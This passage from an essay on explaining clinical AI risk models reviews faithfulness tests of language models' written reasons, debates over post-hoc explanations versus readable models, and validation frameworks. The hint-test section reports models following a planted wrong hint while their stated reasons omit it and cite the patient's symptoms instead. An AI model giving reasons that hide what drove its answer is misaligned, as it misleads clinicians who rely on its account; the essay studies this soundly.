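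None of this shows whether the glucose reading raised the woman's estimate. To find out, someone would have to delete the reading from her notes and run the model again.

### Removing a finding or adding a hint

Deleting a cited finding is one of the two main tests of written reasons. It resembles comprehensiveness, applied to one finding at a time. The other test adds something to the prompt that should not determine the answer, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". Researchers then check whether the answer moves towards the hint and whether the reasons mention it.

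Removal tests whether a stated reason affected the estimate, while the hint test checks whether the reasons omit something that did. Failing the hint test is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because comparing the answers with and without the hint shows that the unmentioned hint changed the answer.

Most of the evidence from both tests comes from multiple-choice medical exam questions, not from risk estimates.

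### Three commercial models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, three models whose internal workings outsiders cannot inspect. Three of the four experiments used the same 100 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

In the first experiment, the models gave up to five reasons for each answer and copied a phrase from the question to support each one. The researchers blanked out one phrase at a time and asked again. Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer.

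Removals corrected wrong answers more often than they made right answers wrong (31% against 5% for ChatGPT). The team interprets this as likely evidence that the models rationalised their answers afterwards. But ChatGPT answered only 8 questions wrongly, Gemini 11 and Claude 14, and the difference was statistically significant only for ChatGPT. A model may also be unsure of an answer it gets wrong, so almost any change to the question could change that answer.

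The second experiment used a subtler cue. The prompt gave three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B, followed by a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the position of the options, but the cue had not influenced the answers.

The third experiment added an explicit hint that pointed to a wrong option.

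| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with the wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Reasons mentioned the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time, whether or not its written reasons mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, none of the three models' reasons mentioned it.

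The model unsurprisingly followed its user's hint, but its written reasons then presented the answer as a conclusion from the patient's symptoms, which is worrying. Hospital notes contain similar hints, such as a referring doctor's guess at the diagnosis.

The team counted mentions by searching for set phrases, which could miss indirect ones. The counting method can change the result substantially. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of hints outside medicine, one automated method rated 69.7% of the models' reasoning faithful and another rated 82.6%.

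In the fourth experiment, the models answered 30 questions that members of the public had posted on a medical forum. Five doctors and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors: potential harm (low is good) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
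| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy, but the lay people trusted all three models about equally. The lay people found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, and the doctors rated those the least accurate. Among ChatGPT's answers, lay people tended to find the more accurate ones harder to understand. These ratings concern the quality of the answers, not whether they reflect the models' reasoning.

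### How many cited concepts changed the answer

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 MedQA questions: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model answered a question and cited five clinical concepts. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again.

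Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was lowest for symptoms (19.2%) and highest for anatomy (31.8%), though these figures come from only 156 and 170 concepts, respectively.

Neither accuracy nor consistency indicated faithfulness on this measure. Removing cited concepts changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. Models that answered more consistently across repeated runs also tended to depend less on the concepts they cited (correlation −0.47). Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and then give plausible reasons for it.

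Chance may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a model gives one answer in 70% of runs and another in 30%. Two runs of the same unaltered question will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so 42% of its cited concepts would seem to matter even if none did. For a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time, the figure is below 10%. The paper reports no control for this random variation.

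In the paper's worked example, a model cited DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, for a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. The test counted the syndrome as a cause of the model's answer, but the paper's summary of the case doesn't mention it. The model had inferred the syndrome, so it is unclear what the researchers removed for the test.

Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. This is weak evidence that the models reasoned differently, because a single model's cited concepts overlapped by 3% to 13% between runs.

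### When a finding matters but is not decisive

The main objection to removal tests is that a finding can contribute to an answer even if removing it doesn't change the answer. An exam question in the first study describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare immune disorder. If any two of these clues are enough, removing one doesn't change the answer, even if the model used all three. The same happens in Model B, the invented risk model in which either warning sign is enough for a high estimate.

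In that example, the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections" but left a later sentence about the baby's hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the information was still there. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) points out that such a test cannot distinguish an unnecessary reason from a redundant one.

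Redundancy could also explain why correct answers seemed less faithful, since easy questions may contain many clues that support the same answer. Removals changed 3.5% of MiniMax's answers to easy questions and 38% of its answers to hard ones.

Afolabi and colleagues accept the objection. They treat their 10% as a lower bound and recommend removing several reasons together. Neither study did this, so the low percentages show only that a doctor can't assume the answer depends on each cited finding, not that most of the findings were irrelevant.

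In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed findings and checked the written reasons as well as the answer. They reversed a symptom ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), swapped "mild" and "severe", or changed the patient's age or sex. They tested 14 models and had written reasons from 11, all of them openly available models. In 72.9% of these edits, the reasons did not mention the new finding and the answer stayed the same.

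That figure is weaker evidence against the explanations than it seems. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. If a change made no difference to the answer, a faithful explanation could reasonably leave it out. It is a worse sign when an explanation still relies on the original finding after the question has changed. After the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama 3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form.

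Based on the published shares, about 19.5% of edits changed the answer. The written reasons mentioned the new finding in only roughly one in seven of those cases, or 2.9% of all edits. Random variation is unlikely to explain the changed answers, because these models always generated the most probable next word. Two of the 11 models accounted for about half of the cases in which the answer changed but the reasons didn't mention the finding.

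The researchers also deleted or altered parts of the written reasoning and let the models continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero. They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. Reasoning can be decorative without being unfaithful, because it may correctly describe how the model reached its answer even if it played no part in producing it.

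### Reasons that help predict other answers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test explanations by prediction instead of single removals. They argue that an explanation that reveals how a model decides should help an observer predict the model's answers for similar patients. They tested 18 models on seven datasets, including ones on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. Each model answered and explained one case, and five other language models then predicted its answer for a second real case, with and without seeing the explanation. The two cases differed in at most two features.

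gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible improvement. Across the models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. The test could detect some combinations that removing one feature at a time misses, because two features could change together.

However, most of the gain remained when an unrelated model wrote the explanation. Explanations from models in the GPT-5 family gave a gain of 35.9%, and substitutes from unrelated models that had given the same answer gave 31.7%. Sensible medical reasoning helps to predict the answers of any competent model. The difference of about 4 percentage points is better evidence that a model's own reasons carry information specific to that model.

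Explanations also misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five got the answer wrong after reading one. For breast cancer, this was 1.8 times as likely when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy.

### Newer models and risk estimates

This study includes the newest models tested in any of the four studies, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between model size and faithfulness among the commercial models, and little benefit from longer reasoning. They also argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because hints mislead newer models less often. All of these models now have successors that the four studies did not test, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models. The results from GPT-4o-mini and the small open models are the least likely to apply.

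There is little evidence from actual risk estimates. In *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026), several language models write up the evidence about a patient and another combines it into a probability. The probability of death correlated with the written evidence (0.33 and 0.56 on two datasets), but the probability of readmission barely did (−0.02 and 0.07), so a doctor reading the evidence on readmission would have learned almost nothing about why one patient's estimate was higher than another's.

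*DeVisE* (2025) comes closer to a removal test for risk models. It alters patient records and examines how language models' predictions of death and length of stay in intensive care respond. Jiang and colleagues found no test of whether a model's written reasons are faithful when it works from free-text records that build up over time, as REVEAL does.

Risk estimates would suit such a test better than exam questions do, because a probability can show an effect too small to change an exam answer. Llama assigns a probability to its prediction of diabetes, so researchers could replace the 40-year-old woman's glucose reading with a normal one, then change the muscle enzyme as well, and record how far the probability moved each time.

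## Are approximate explanations worth having, or should risk models be readable from the start?

SHAP lists, LIME coefficients and a language model's written reasons all leave out most of the computation behind an estimate. Three influential critiques conclude that doctors should not rely on such explanations, but differ on what should replace them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends models that people can read. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) accepts an unreadable model, or "black box", if it proves safe and effective in use. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) also puts rigorous validation ahead of explanation.

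### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin's argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would compute the same thing as the model.
2. It could then replace the model, so nobody would need the original.
3. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
4. If it is wrong for one patient in ten and nobody knows which, a doctor cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the model.

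Step 3 holds for a surrogate such as LIME's fitted line, which makes its own predictions. It fails for narrower explanations, because a statement can leave things out without being false. "Correcting the blood pressure alone would lower this estimate to 10%" is exactly true of Model A, the invented model whose estimate is high only when both warning signs are present. In Markus and colleagues' terms, this statement is sound but incomplete. Exact SHAP values are also true of the average they measure, and readers make a mistake when they interpret them as measuring something else.

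Software can locate some of the errors by comparing the surrogate's estimate with the model's for each patient, so step 4 is wrong to assume that nobody can. In the eye disease data, software could have withheld LIME's explanation for the 46% of patients whose surrogate and model predictions differed.

Rudin's better objection is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again usually rely on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in her American data. A surrogate could reproduce the predictions with a rule about race even if the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.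 She would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Comparing outputs does not catch this error. Interventional SHAP, unlike conditional SHAP, avoids it by giving no credit to unused inputs.

The argument's final step doesn't follow, because a hospital that distrusts the explanation may still have other grounds for trusting the model, such as a good trial.

### False understanding

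Babic and colleagues argue that the reasons a post-hoc explanation gives need not be the black box's actual reasons, or causally related to them, because a second algorithm produces them by fitting a simple function to the black box's outputs. A doctor who reads them learns little about how the model works but feels better informed, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They add that after a mistake, such reasons can mislead investigators about its source.

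Their description fits LIME better than Tree SHAP or Integrated Gradients, which calculate attributions from the model's own branches or gradients. Those attributions depend on what the model computes, even if readers misinterpret them. Experiments can also help determine whether the resulting understanding is false. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that explanations can give "functional understanding", the ability to predict how the output will respond to changed inputs. It cites an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved this ability. The impossibility theorems show that such an improvement can't be guaranteed for flexible models, but they don't rule it out in a particular case.

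The evidence on whether explanations create false confidence is also mixed. In the insulin study, explanations made senior clinicians more confident but hardly changed their accuracy, as Babic and colleagues would expect. Hatherley and colleagues, however, cite a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the model alone. But a heat map can improve accuracy by directing attention to a lesion, even if the radiologist understands the model no better.

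Hatherley and colleagues also suspect a double standard, since human experts often cannot report how they reached a judgement and doctors rely on their explanations anyway. The comparison is partly fair, but a doctor can question a colleague further and may know from experience when that colleague tends to be wrong, neither of which a ranked list allows.

### Can an explanation support a decision about one patient?

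Ghassemi and colleagues object particularly to using explanations to judge single predictions. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports their view that explanations can help to describe a model's general behaviour, but that to judge a single prediction, the reader has to decide whether its explanation is sensible. Readers often cannot check this, so they rely on intuition, which gives them no good reason to trust the estimate.

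Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But body mass index and glucose in a patient record have clear meanings, so a clinician may be able to use them to judge whether an estimate is sensible.

The reply is only half right, because naming an input makes clear which value the explanation refers to but not how the model used it, as the identical "+20, +20" lists for Models A and B showed. Some inputs also carry information that their names don't suggest. For example, the presence of a laboratory test may reflect that staff were worried enough to order it. In the rectal cancer study, predictions were no more likely to be correct when their explanations agreed with experts' views.

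Cinà and colleagues have a better answer to the recommendation to rely on validation. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, because a hospital can demand both. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients. Developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before a trial starts, or to decide which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups.

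Both sides also appeal to medical practice. Babic and colleagues point out that many doctors prescribe approved drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them. Cinà and colleagues answer that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because complex tools can fail in ways that users need to control. Both comparisons are fair, but the second supports explanations only if they reveal failures. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, suggests that doctors instead need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data came from a different population.

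### Explanations as idealisations

Scientists often learn from descriptions they know to be false. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who argues that tools for understanding black boxes, like scientific models and idealisations, need not be truthful representations.

An approximation supports understanding when its users know its limits. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Physicists can still use it to predict how a gas behaves because they know that the error grows at high pressure and low temperature, so they can tell when to stop using the law.

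LIME's explanation of Model A can meet this standard because the model is tiny.

| Warning signs present | Model A's estimate | LIME's line |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45% | 42% |
| One | 10% | 17% |
| Neither | 5% | −8% |

A doctor who saw the whole table would know that the line is close for the current patient, too high after one correction and absurd after two. But a ward display would show only the slope of 25 points per sign. For a model with 50 inputs, nobody could compile the full table.

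The idealisation defence therefore works only to the extent that someone has measured the errors and reported where they occur. Without that information, a doctor can still use the explanation to form hypotheses, but has no basis to rely on it for a particular patient. An approximation tuned to typical cases is more likely to fail for unusual patients, who are often the ones who matter most on a ward.

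### Reading a model that learned a dangerous rule

A generalised additive model, one alternative to a black box, gives each input its own curve and adds the results:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

Here b is a constant and each f is a curve that a doctor can look at. The doctor finds the patient's value on each curve, adds the heights and converts the total to a risk. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs. A points score replaces the curves with whole numbers, which an algorithm can choose from data. Rudin shows a score for re-arrest with five yes-or-no items, four worth one point and one worth minus one. The total ranges from −1 (11.9% risk) to 4 (95.3% risk).

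The best-known argument for such models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict death from pneumonia. The most accurate model was a neural network. According to a summary by Verma and Gill (2021), it had a 0.86 chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a model built from readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned the pattern mentioned earlier, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recalls that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Aggressive treatment protected these patients, and Caruana (2017) notes that they also tended to seek care sooner.

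The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, which made it unsafe for deciding whom to admit. The team chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy, because they could change its asthma weight by hand. For example, if the weight is −0.4 and a patient's estimated risk would be 10% without it, the weight lowers the estimate to 6.9%. Setting the weight to zero restores the 10%.

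A SHAP list might also have shown asthma lowering the risk, so the case doesn't prove that only a readable model can expose such a fault. Readable models have a clearer advantage in repairing it. If developers delete the asthma input, either a neural network or a readable model may still learn the pattern from related inputs, such as inhaler prescriptions, but developers can inspect the readable model's weights on those inputs.

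Caruana also asked what other bad patterns the network had learned that the rules had missed. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) gives a partial answer from later additive models of pneumonia risk, in which a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway also appeared to lower risk. Caruana adds that the same model would be right for an insurer who wants to know which patients die under current care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

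### A test for readability, applied to PREDICT

"Readable" needs a definition, since a regression with 10,000 inputs is as opaque in practice as many neural networks. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test in which the developer divides the model into parts and states what each part does, with evidence that others can check. The developer then explains how the parts combine, level by level, until the explanation covers the whole model. A model that passes is inherently explainable, but one that fails may still be explainable.

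The regression with 10,000 inputs passes the first stage because each coefficient is easy to describe, but it usually fails the second because a reader learns almost nothing from being told that all 10,000 add up. Merry and colleagues argue that densely connected networks fail at the first stage. Even a network with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible subsets of connections, too many to check one by one for meaningful parts, though other methods might still find them.

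They apply the test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of a heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event within five years. Its developers fitted it to records from 401,752 patients. It has 12 inputs and three interactions, with separate equations for women and men. For women:

risk = 1 − 0.9832^H

H is the product of the patient's hazard ratios, each of which multiplies the rate of events. The table adds one factor at a time for a woman whose age (56), blood pressure and cholesterol ratio are average and who is in the reference group for everything else.

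| Factor added | Hazard ratio | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7% |
| Current smoking | 1.86 | 3.1% |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 2.44 | 7.4% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 1.40 | 10.2% |

A doctor can use the equation to calculate exactly how the estimate would change if one input changed, without a separate explanation method. For an ex-smoker, the ratio is 1.09 instead of 1.86, so the last estimate would fall from 10.2% to 6.1%.

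The final row shows that a readable model can still mislead. The drugs appear to raise risk because doctors prescribe them to people already at higher risk. The asthma case was the reverse, since treatment made a dangerous condition look protective. A reader can see that the coefficient is positive, but not why. Merry and colleagues accept that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong".

Explanations of readable models can be wrong too. Merry and colleagues state that ex-smokers have a 15% to 25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the hazard ratios printed beneath, 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, imply 8% to 9%. They had drafted the explanation with a generative AI tool and then checked it by hand. Strictly, their published explanation fails their own test, although PREDICT would pass once someone corrected the sentence. The mistake is easy to find because the true numbers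 are next to it, whereas a mistake in describing a neural network would not be.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth when the data consist of meaningful measurements in a table. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms she compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and correcting the data improved performance more than changing the algorithm did. She also reports that three simple rules predicted re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. Shorter models also give users fewer chances to enter data incorrectly. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 items contain at least one error, compared with 11% of forms with 12 items.

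Clinical results vary more. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms, and Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* describes additive models as "often as accurate" as unrestricted ones. But logistic regression was clearly less accurate than the neural network on pneumonia and boosted trees on the Brisbane ward. A hospital that gave up that much accuracy would miss more deteriorating patients or raise more false alarms.

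Those two comparisons may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because there are better readable models than plain logistic regression. Logistic regression fits a straight line to each input, so it can't assign high risk to both very low and very high blood pressure, as an additive model can. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. For the Brisbane ward, that would mean fitting a good additive model to the same patients. Babic and colleagues agree with her that complex models often gain little on small sets of structured records, but they expect larger losses from restricting models of images or genetic data.

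### Large errors that readers of a clear model miss

People who can see how a model works may still not notice when it fails. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's coefficients, and the model had either two inputs or eight.

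People who saw a two-input model of apartment prices with its coefficients were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than others did. When the model overpriced two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the coefficients corrected the errors less than people who could not.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartments. In the last experiment, they told some participants that the odd apartments were unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared. In an experiment that asked people for their own estimate before showing them the model, those shown the coefficients were also better at correcting errors.

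Doctors know more about patients than most people know about apartment prices, so the effect may be a different size in hospitals. But many clinicians in the *JAMA* trial also failed to correct for a biased model whose heat maps pointed to its flaw. A readable risk score would probably still need a warning when a patient has an unusual combination of values.

### Auditing a model and justifying a decision

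The researchers who discovered the asthma rule were studying a model and had time to ask doctors about it, whereas a doctor answering an alert has one patient and a few minutes. Several critics of post-hoc explanations object much less to their use in auditing than in the care of individual patients. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may use them to form hypotheses and improve a system, and Ghassemi recommends them for audits and monitoring. Even Rudin accepts that an explanation would have revealed that an X-ray model relied on the word "portable", printed on images from mobile machines.

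Explanations can be accurate enough for an audit even if their errors would mislead a doctor. Suppose a ward model relies mainly on length of stay in 300 of 1,000 alerts, and an explanation method is wrong about this for 10% of the alerts that do and 10% of those that don't. It will name length of stay in 340 alerts, 270 of them correctly and 70 wrongly. A developer who sees 34% instead of 30% will still investigate, and will lose some time if the lead is false. But a doctor who reads one of those 340 explanations has a 21% chance of being misled about the model, and may dismiss a correct alert as a result.

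Adding more patients does not help if the errors all go in the same direction. For the Brisbane neural network, Deep Taylor ranked administrative factors first far less often than SHAP did, so an auditor using Deep Taylor might have seen no problem. Hatherley and colleagues cite a finding by Julius Adebayo and colleagues that explanations may fail to reveal misleading correlations that nobody already suspects. Cinà and colleagues add that people can deliberately fool SHAP, which matters if a hospital is auditing a vendor's model. An auditor should therefore change the suspect input and rerun the model before drawing a conclusion, and should not take lists that show no problem as proof that the model is sound.

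Hatherley and colleagues suggest that doctors could justify a decision about one patient by combining an explanation with facts about how the model was built, how reliable it is and where it tends to fail. Those facts can support the decision even if the explanation is unfaithful. But Hatherley and colleagues also describe a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money when the real reason is a threat to the manager's own position. Lack of money may be a good justification, yet finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, a doctor who replaces a faulty oxygen probe because an unfaithful explanation listed oxygen as a cause of an alert may find that the alert stays on. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue more generally that current explanations cannot guide action.

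Babic and colleagues would instead let users request the model's output for different inputs, which directly answers a doctor's question about the probe. They make an exception for decisions about who gets scarce treatment. If a model's estimate of kidney damage determines which patients receive dialysis, they argue, the hospital should use a readable model and state the rule in advance, even if that model is somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires the hospital to be open about how it allocates the machines.

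## How should an explanation be validated before it is used in care?

A hospital that shows explanations with its alerts has to test the explanations as well as the model. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for testing explanations in medical imaging. All four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but their framework is research and, according to the paper's disclaimer, does not represent FDA policy.

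### Four separate measurements

Lago and colleagues separately measure an explanation's plausibility, fidelity, usefulness and consistency. An explanation is consistent if it stays similar when the input changes slightly, for example because a patient moved during a scan.

Developers can measure consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, on data they already have. They then test only the methods that pass all three in a study with clinicians, which costs much more.

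The team tested the framework on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because software had generated the images, the researchers knew where each lesion was and could vary the radiation dose without exposing anyone. They trained a neural network on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and tested it on 5 mm lesions to make the task harder. Two methods produced heat maps of the image areas the network had used. Eigen CAM extracts the main patterns in the network's internal activity, while Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and measures how the output changes.

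| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Change the radiation dose or rotate the image | Heat maps changed notably, although the network's accuracy was stable |
| Plausibility | Measure the overlap between the highlighted area and the lesion | Ablation CAM scored significantly higher |
| Fidelity | Scramble the network's weights, or mask the most highlighted area | Ablation CAM scored higher; masking Eigen CAM's area did little harm to accuracy |
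| Usefulness | None | Not measured |

Part of the fidelity evidence is hard to interpret. In one example, the researchers masked the most highlighted area, and the heat map changed a lot but the prediction did not. They take this as a sign of higher fidelity because the heat map responded to the masking. But the paper also describes deletion tests, in which removing the most important feature should change the output most. By that standard, the unchanged prediction counts against the heat map. The change in the heat map could equally be a sign of inconsistency, since the prediction stayed the same.

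The order of the tests is also a problem. Lago and colleagues give the example of a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of an image to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. A faithful heat map would highlight that information and score badly for plausibility. If developers then dropped the method, clinicians would never see the explanation that exposed the flaw. A hospital should therefore record plausibility but not reject a method because of it.

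The results go on a scorecard with two parts. The descriptive part covers the method and software version, the intended audience and task, known failures, and how the developers ran the validation. The quantitative part gives the results for the four criteria and should explain what each one means and how much weight it carries. Lago and colleagues set no pass marks, because an acceptable score depends on the task. Developers have to choose and justify their own thresholds, so two scorecards can both show a pass for very different results.

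### From scans to patient records

The framework focuses on heat maps, but Lago and colleagues expect its criteria to be a starting point for evaluating other explanations, including SHAP values. Only the usefulness test can be applied to patient records without adaptation.

Rotating a mammogram does not change what it shows, so the heat map should rotate with it. Few changes to a patient record are so clearly irrelevant to the patient's condition. If a patient's breathing rate rises from 22 to 24, the patient may be getting worse, and the explanation ought to change. A fair consistency test would therefore use differences that staff know to be noise, such as two blood pressure readings taken a minute apart, and would report separately the cases in which the model's risk estimate changed.

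Plausibility is harder to score because a record has no equivalent of a lesion with a known location. On the Brisbane ward, the closest equivalent is the vital sign that later set off the red flag, and only patients who deteriorated have such a sign.

Testing an explanation's fidelity by masking inputs can create patient records that could not occur in reality. The white-box check, which Lago and colleagues also describe, transfers better to clinical risk models. Developers run the explanation method on a model they can read, such as a decision tree, and compare the explanation with the model's actual rule. Readable models can perform well on patient records, so this check is closer to the real task than it would be for images.

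### Explanation cards

An explanation can do well on all four criteria and still lead a doctor to a false conclusion. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that whoever provides an explanation should also provide a card listing the conclusions the explanation does and does not support, which readers now have to work out for themselves.

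Their medical example uses a public dataset on heart disease. A doctor sees that a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor also sees a dependence plot, which shows many patients' SHAP values for age against their ages. The values rise with age and are around zero at 53. The doctor might draw three conclusions:

- Similar patients of about the same age have similar SHAP values for age.
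- The model would give this patient a higher risk at 53.
- The model's estimates rise with age.

All three can be false. In a forest of 100 deep trees, some of one patient's 50 nearest neighbours had positive SHAP values for age and others had negative ones, even when they were almost the same age. In a boosted tree model, the plot around another patient rose with age, but the estimate fell when the researchers increased only that patient's age.

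This can happen because age also affects the SHAP values of other inputs. Suppose a model uses only age and angina (chest pain) during exercise, and a patient with angina gets these values:

| | Age 43 | Age 53 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value for age | −0.22 | 0 |
| SHAP value for angina | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Total above the average score | +0.28 | +0.20 |

The plot for age shows a rise of 0.22, but the patient's score falls by 0.08. The rest of age's effect is in the plot for angina, where the doctor has no reason to look for it.

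To build the card, the provider takes the 50 patients most similar to this one and plots their SHAP values. Software then varies each patient's age, holds the other inputs fixed and records how the model's estimate changes. Two dotted lines on the plot mark the upper and lower limits of those changes. The doctor should use the plot as a rough guide to how the model responds to age only if the lines are close together.

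Günther and colleagues also prove when such plots are reliable. If each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own input, the model is close to a generalised additive model among those patients. With d inputs, the mean squared error of the additive version is at most d² × ε, where ε limits how much each SHAP value varies, on average, among patients with the same value for that input. With 50 inputs, the bound is 2,500 × ε, so it guarantees little unless ε is tiny. They also suggest measuring the error directly, which is more informative.

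The cards have limits. The "similar" patients on the example card are men aged 29 to 62, and a card for a ward model with many more inputs might have to compare patients who are even less alike. Changing one input at a time can also produce impossible records when inputs overlap, as current and lowest oxygen saturation do. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misreadings, and they acknowledge that the SHAP card is fairly technical. For a complex model, the card may often show only that the doctor can't use the plot to predict the model's response.

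### A sequence for the ward deterioration model

The seven steps below combine these proposals with evidence from earlier experiments. The last column shows which steps researchers have proposed and which are inferences from their results.

| Step | What a good result rules out | What it cannot rule out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question | Testing one claim while staff rely on another | A wrong answer to that question | Published: Lago and colleagues' scorecard; Shanklin and colleagues |
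| 2. Test on a known rule | A method that fails even in simple cases | Failure on the real model | Published: the white-box check |
| 3. Replace the listed inputs | A list no better than a random one | Errors that other replacements would reveal | Published parts; the combination is inferred |
| 4. Retrain and compare patient groups | Large instability or large gaps between groups | Small gaps, and errors shared by every version | Inferred |
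| 5. Record clinicians' expectations first | Approval that comes only from hindsight | A plausible but unfaithful list | Inferred |
| 6. Plant known flaws | Reviewers who miss most flaws of those kinds | Flaws that nobody thought to plant | Inferred |
| 7. Run a trial with wrong predictions | Large harm to decisions in the cases tested | Changes in behaviour after months of use | Trial published; the emphasis on wrong predictions is inferred |

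The first step is to settle which question the explanation answers. If the ward display lists three factors beside each alert, the hospital could decide that the list means "if these three inputs had the values of a similar patient just below the alarm threshold, the model would not have raised the alert". Software can check that claim. Some questions, such as the one about a loose oxygen probe, need only a second run of the model and no explanation method.

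Developers can test an explanation method on a simple rule they have written by hand, applying the rule to real ward records to preserve the correlations between vital signs. Models A and B can serve as two such rules. Model A needs both warning signs for a high estimate, so replacing either one turns off the alert. In Model B, either sign is enough, so when both are present, turning off the alert requires replacing both, and the explanation has to list both. A method that fails this test should be rejected, but passing is only weak evidence that it can explain a model with 1,000 trees.

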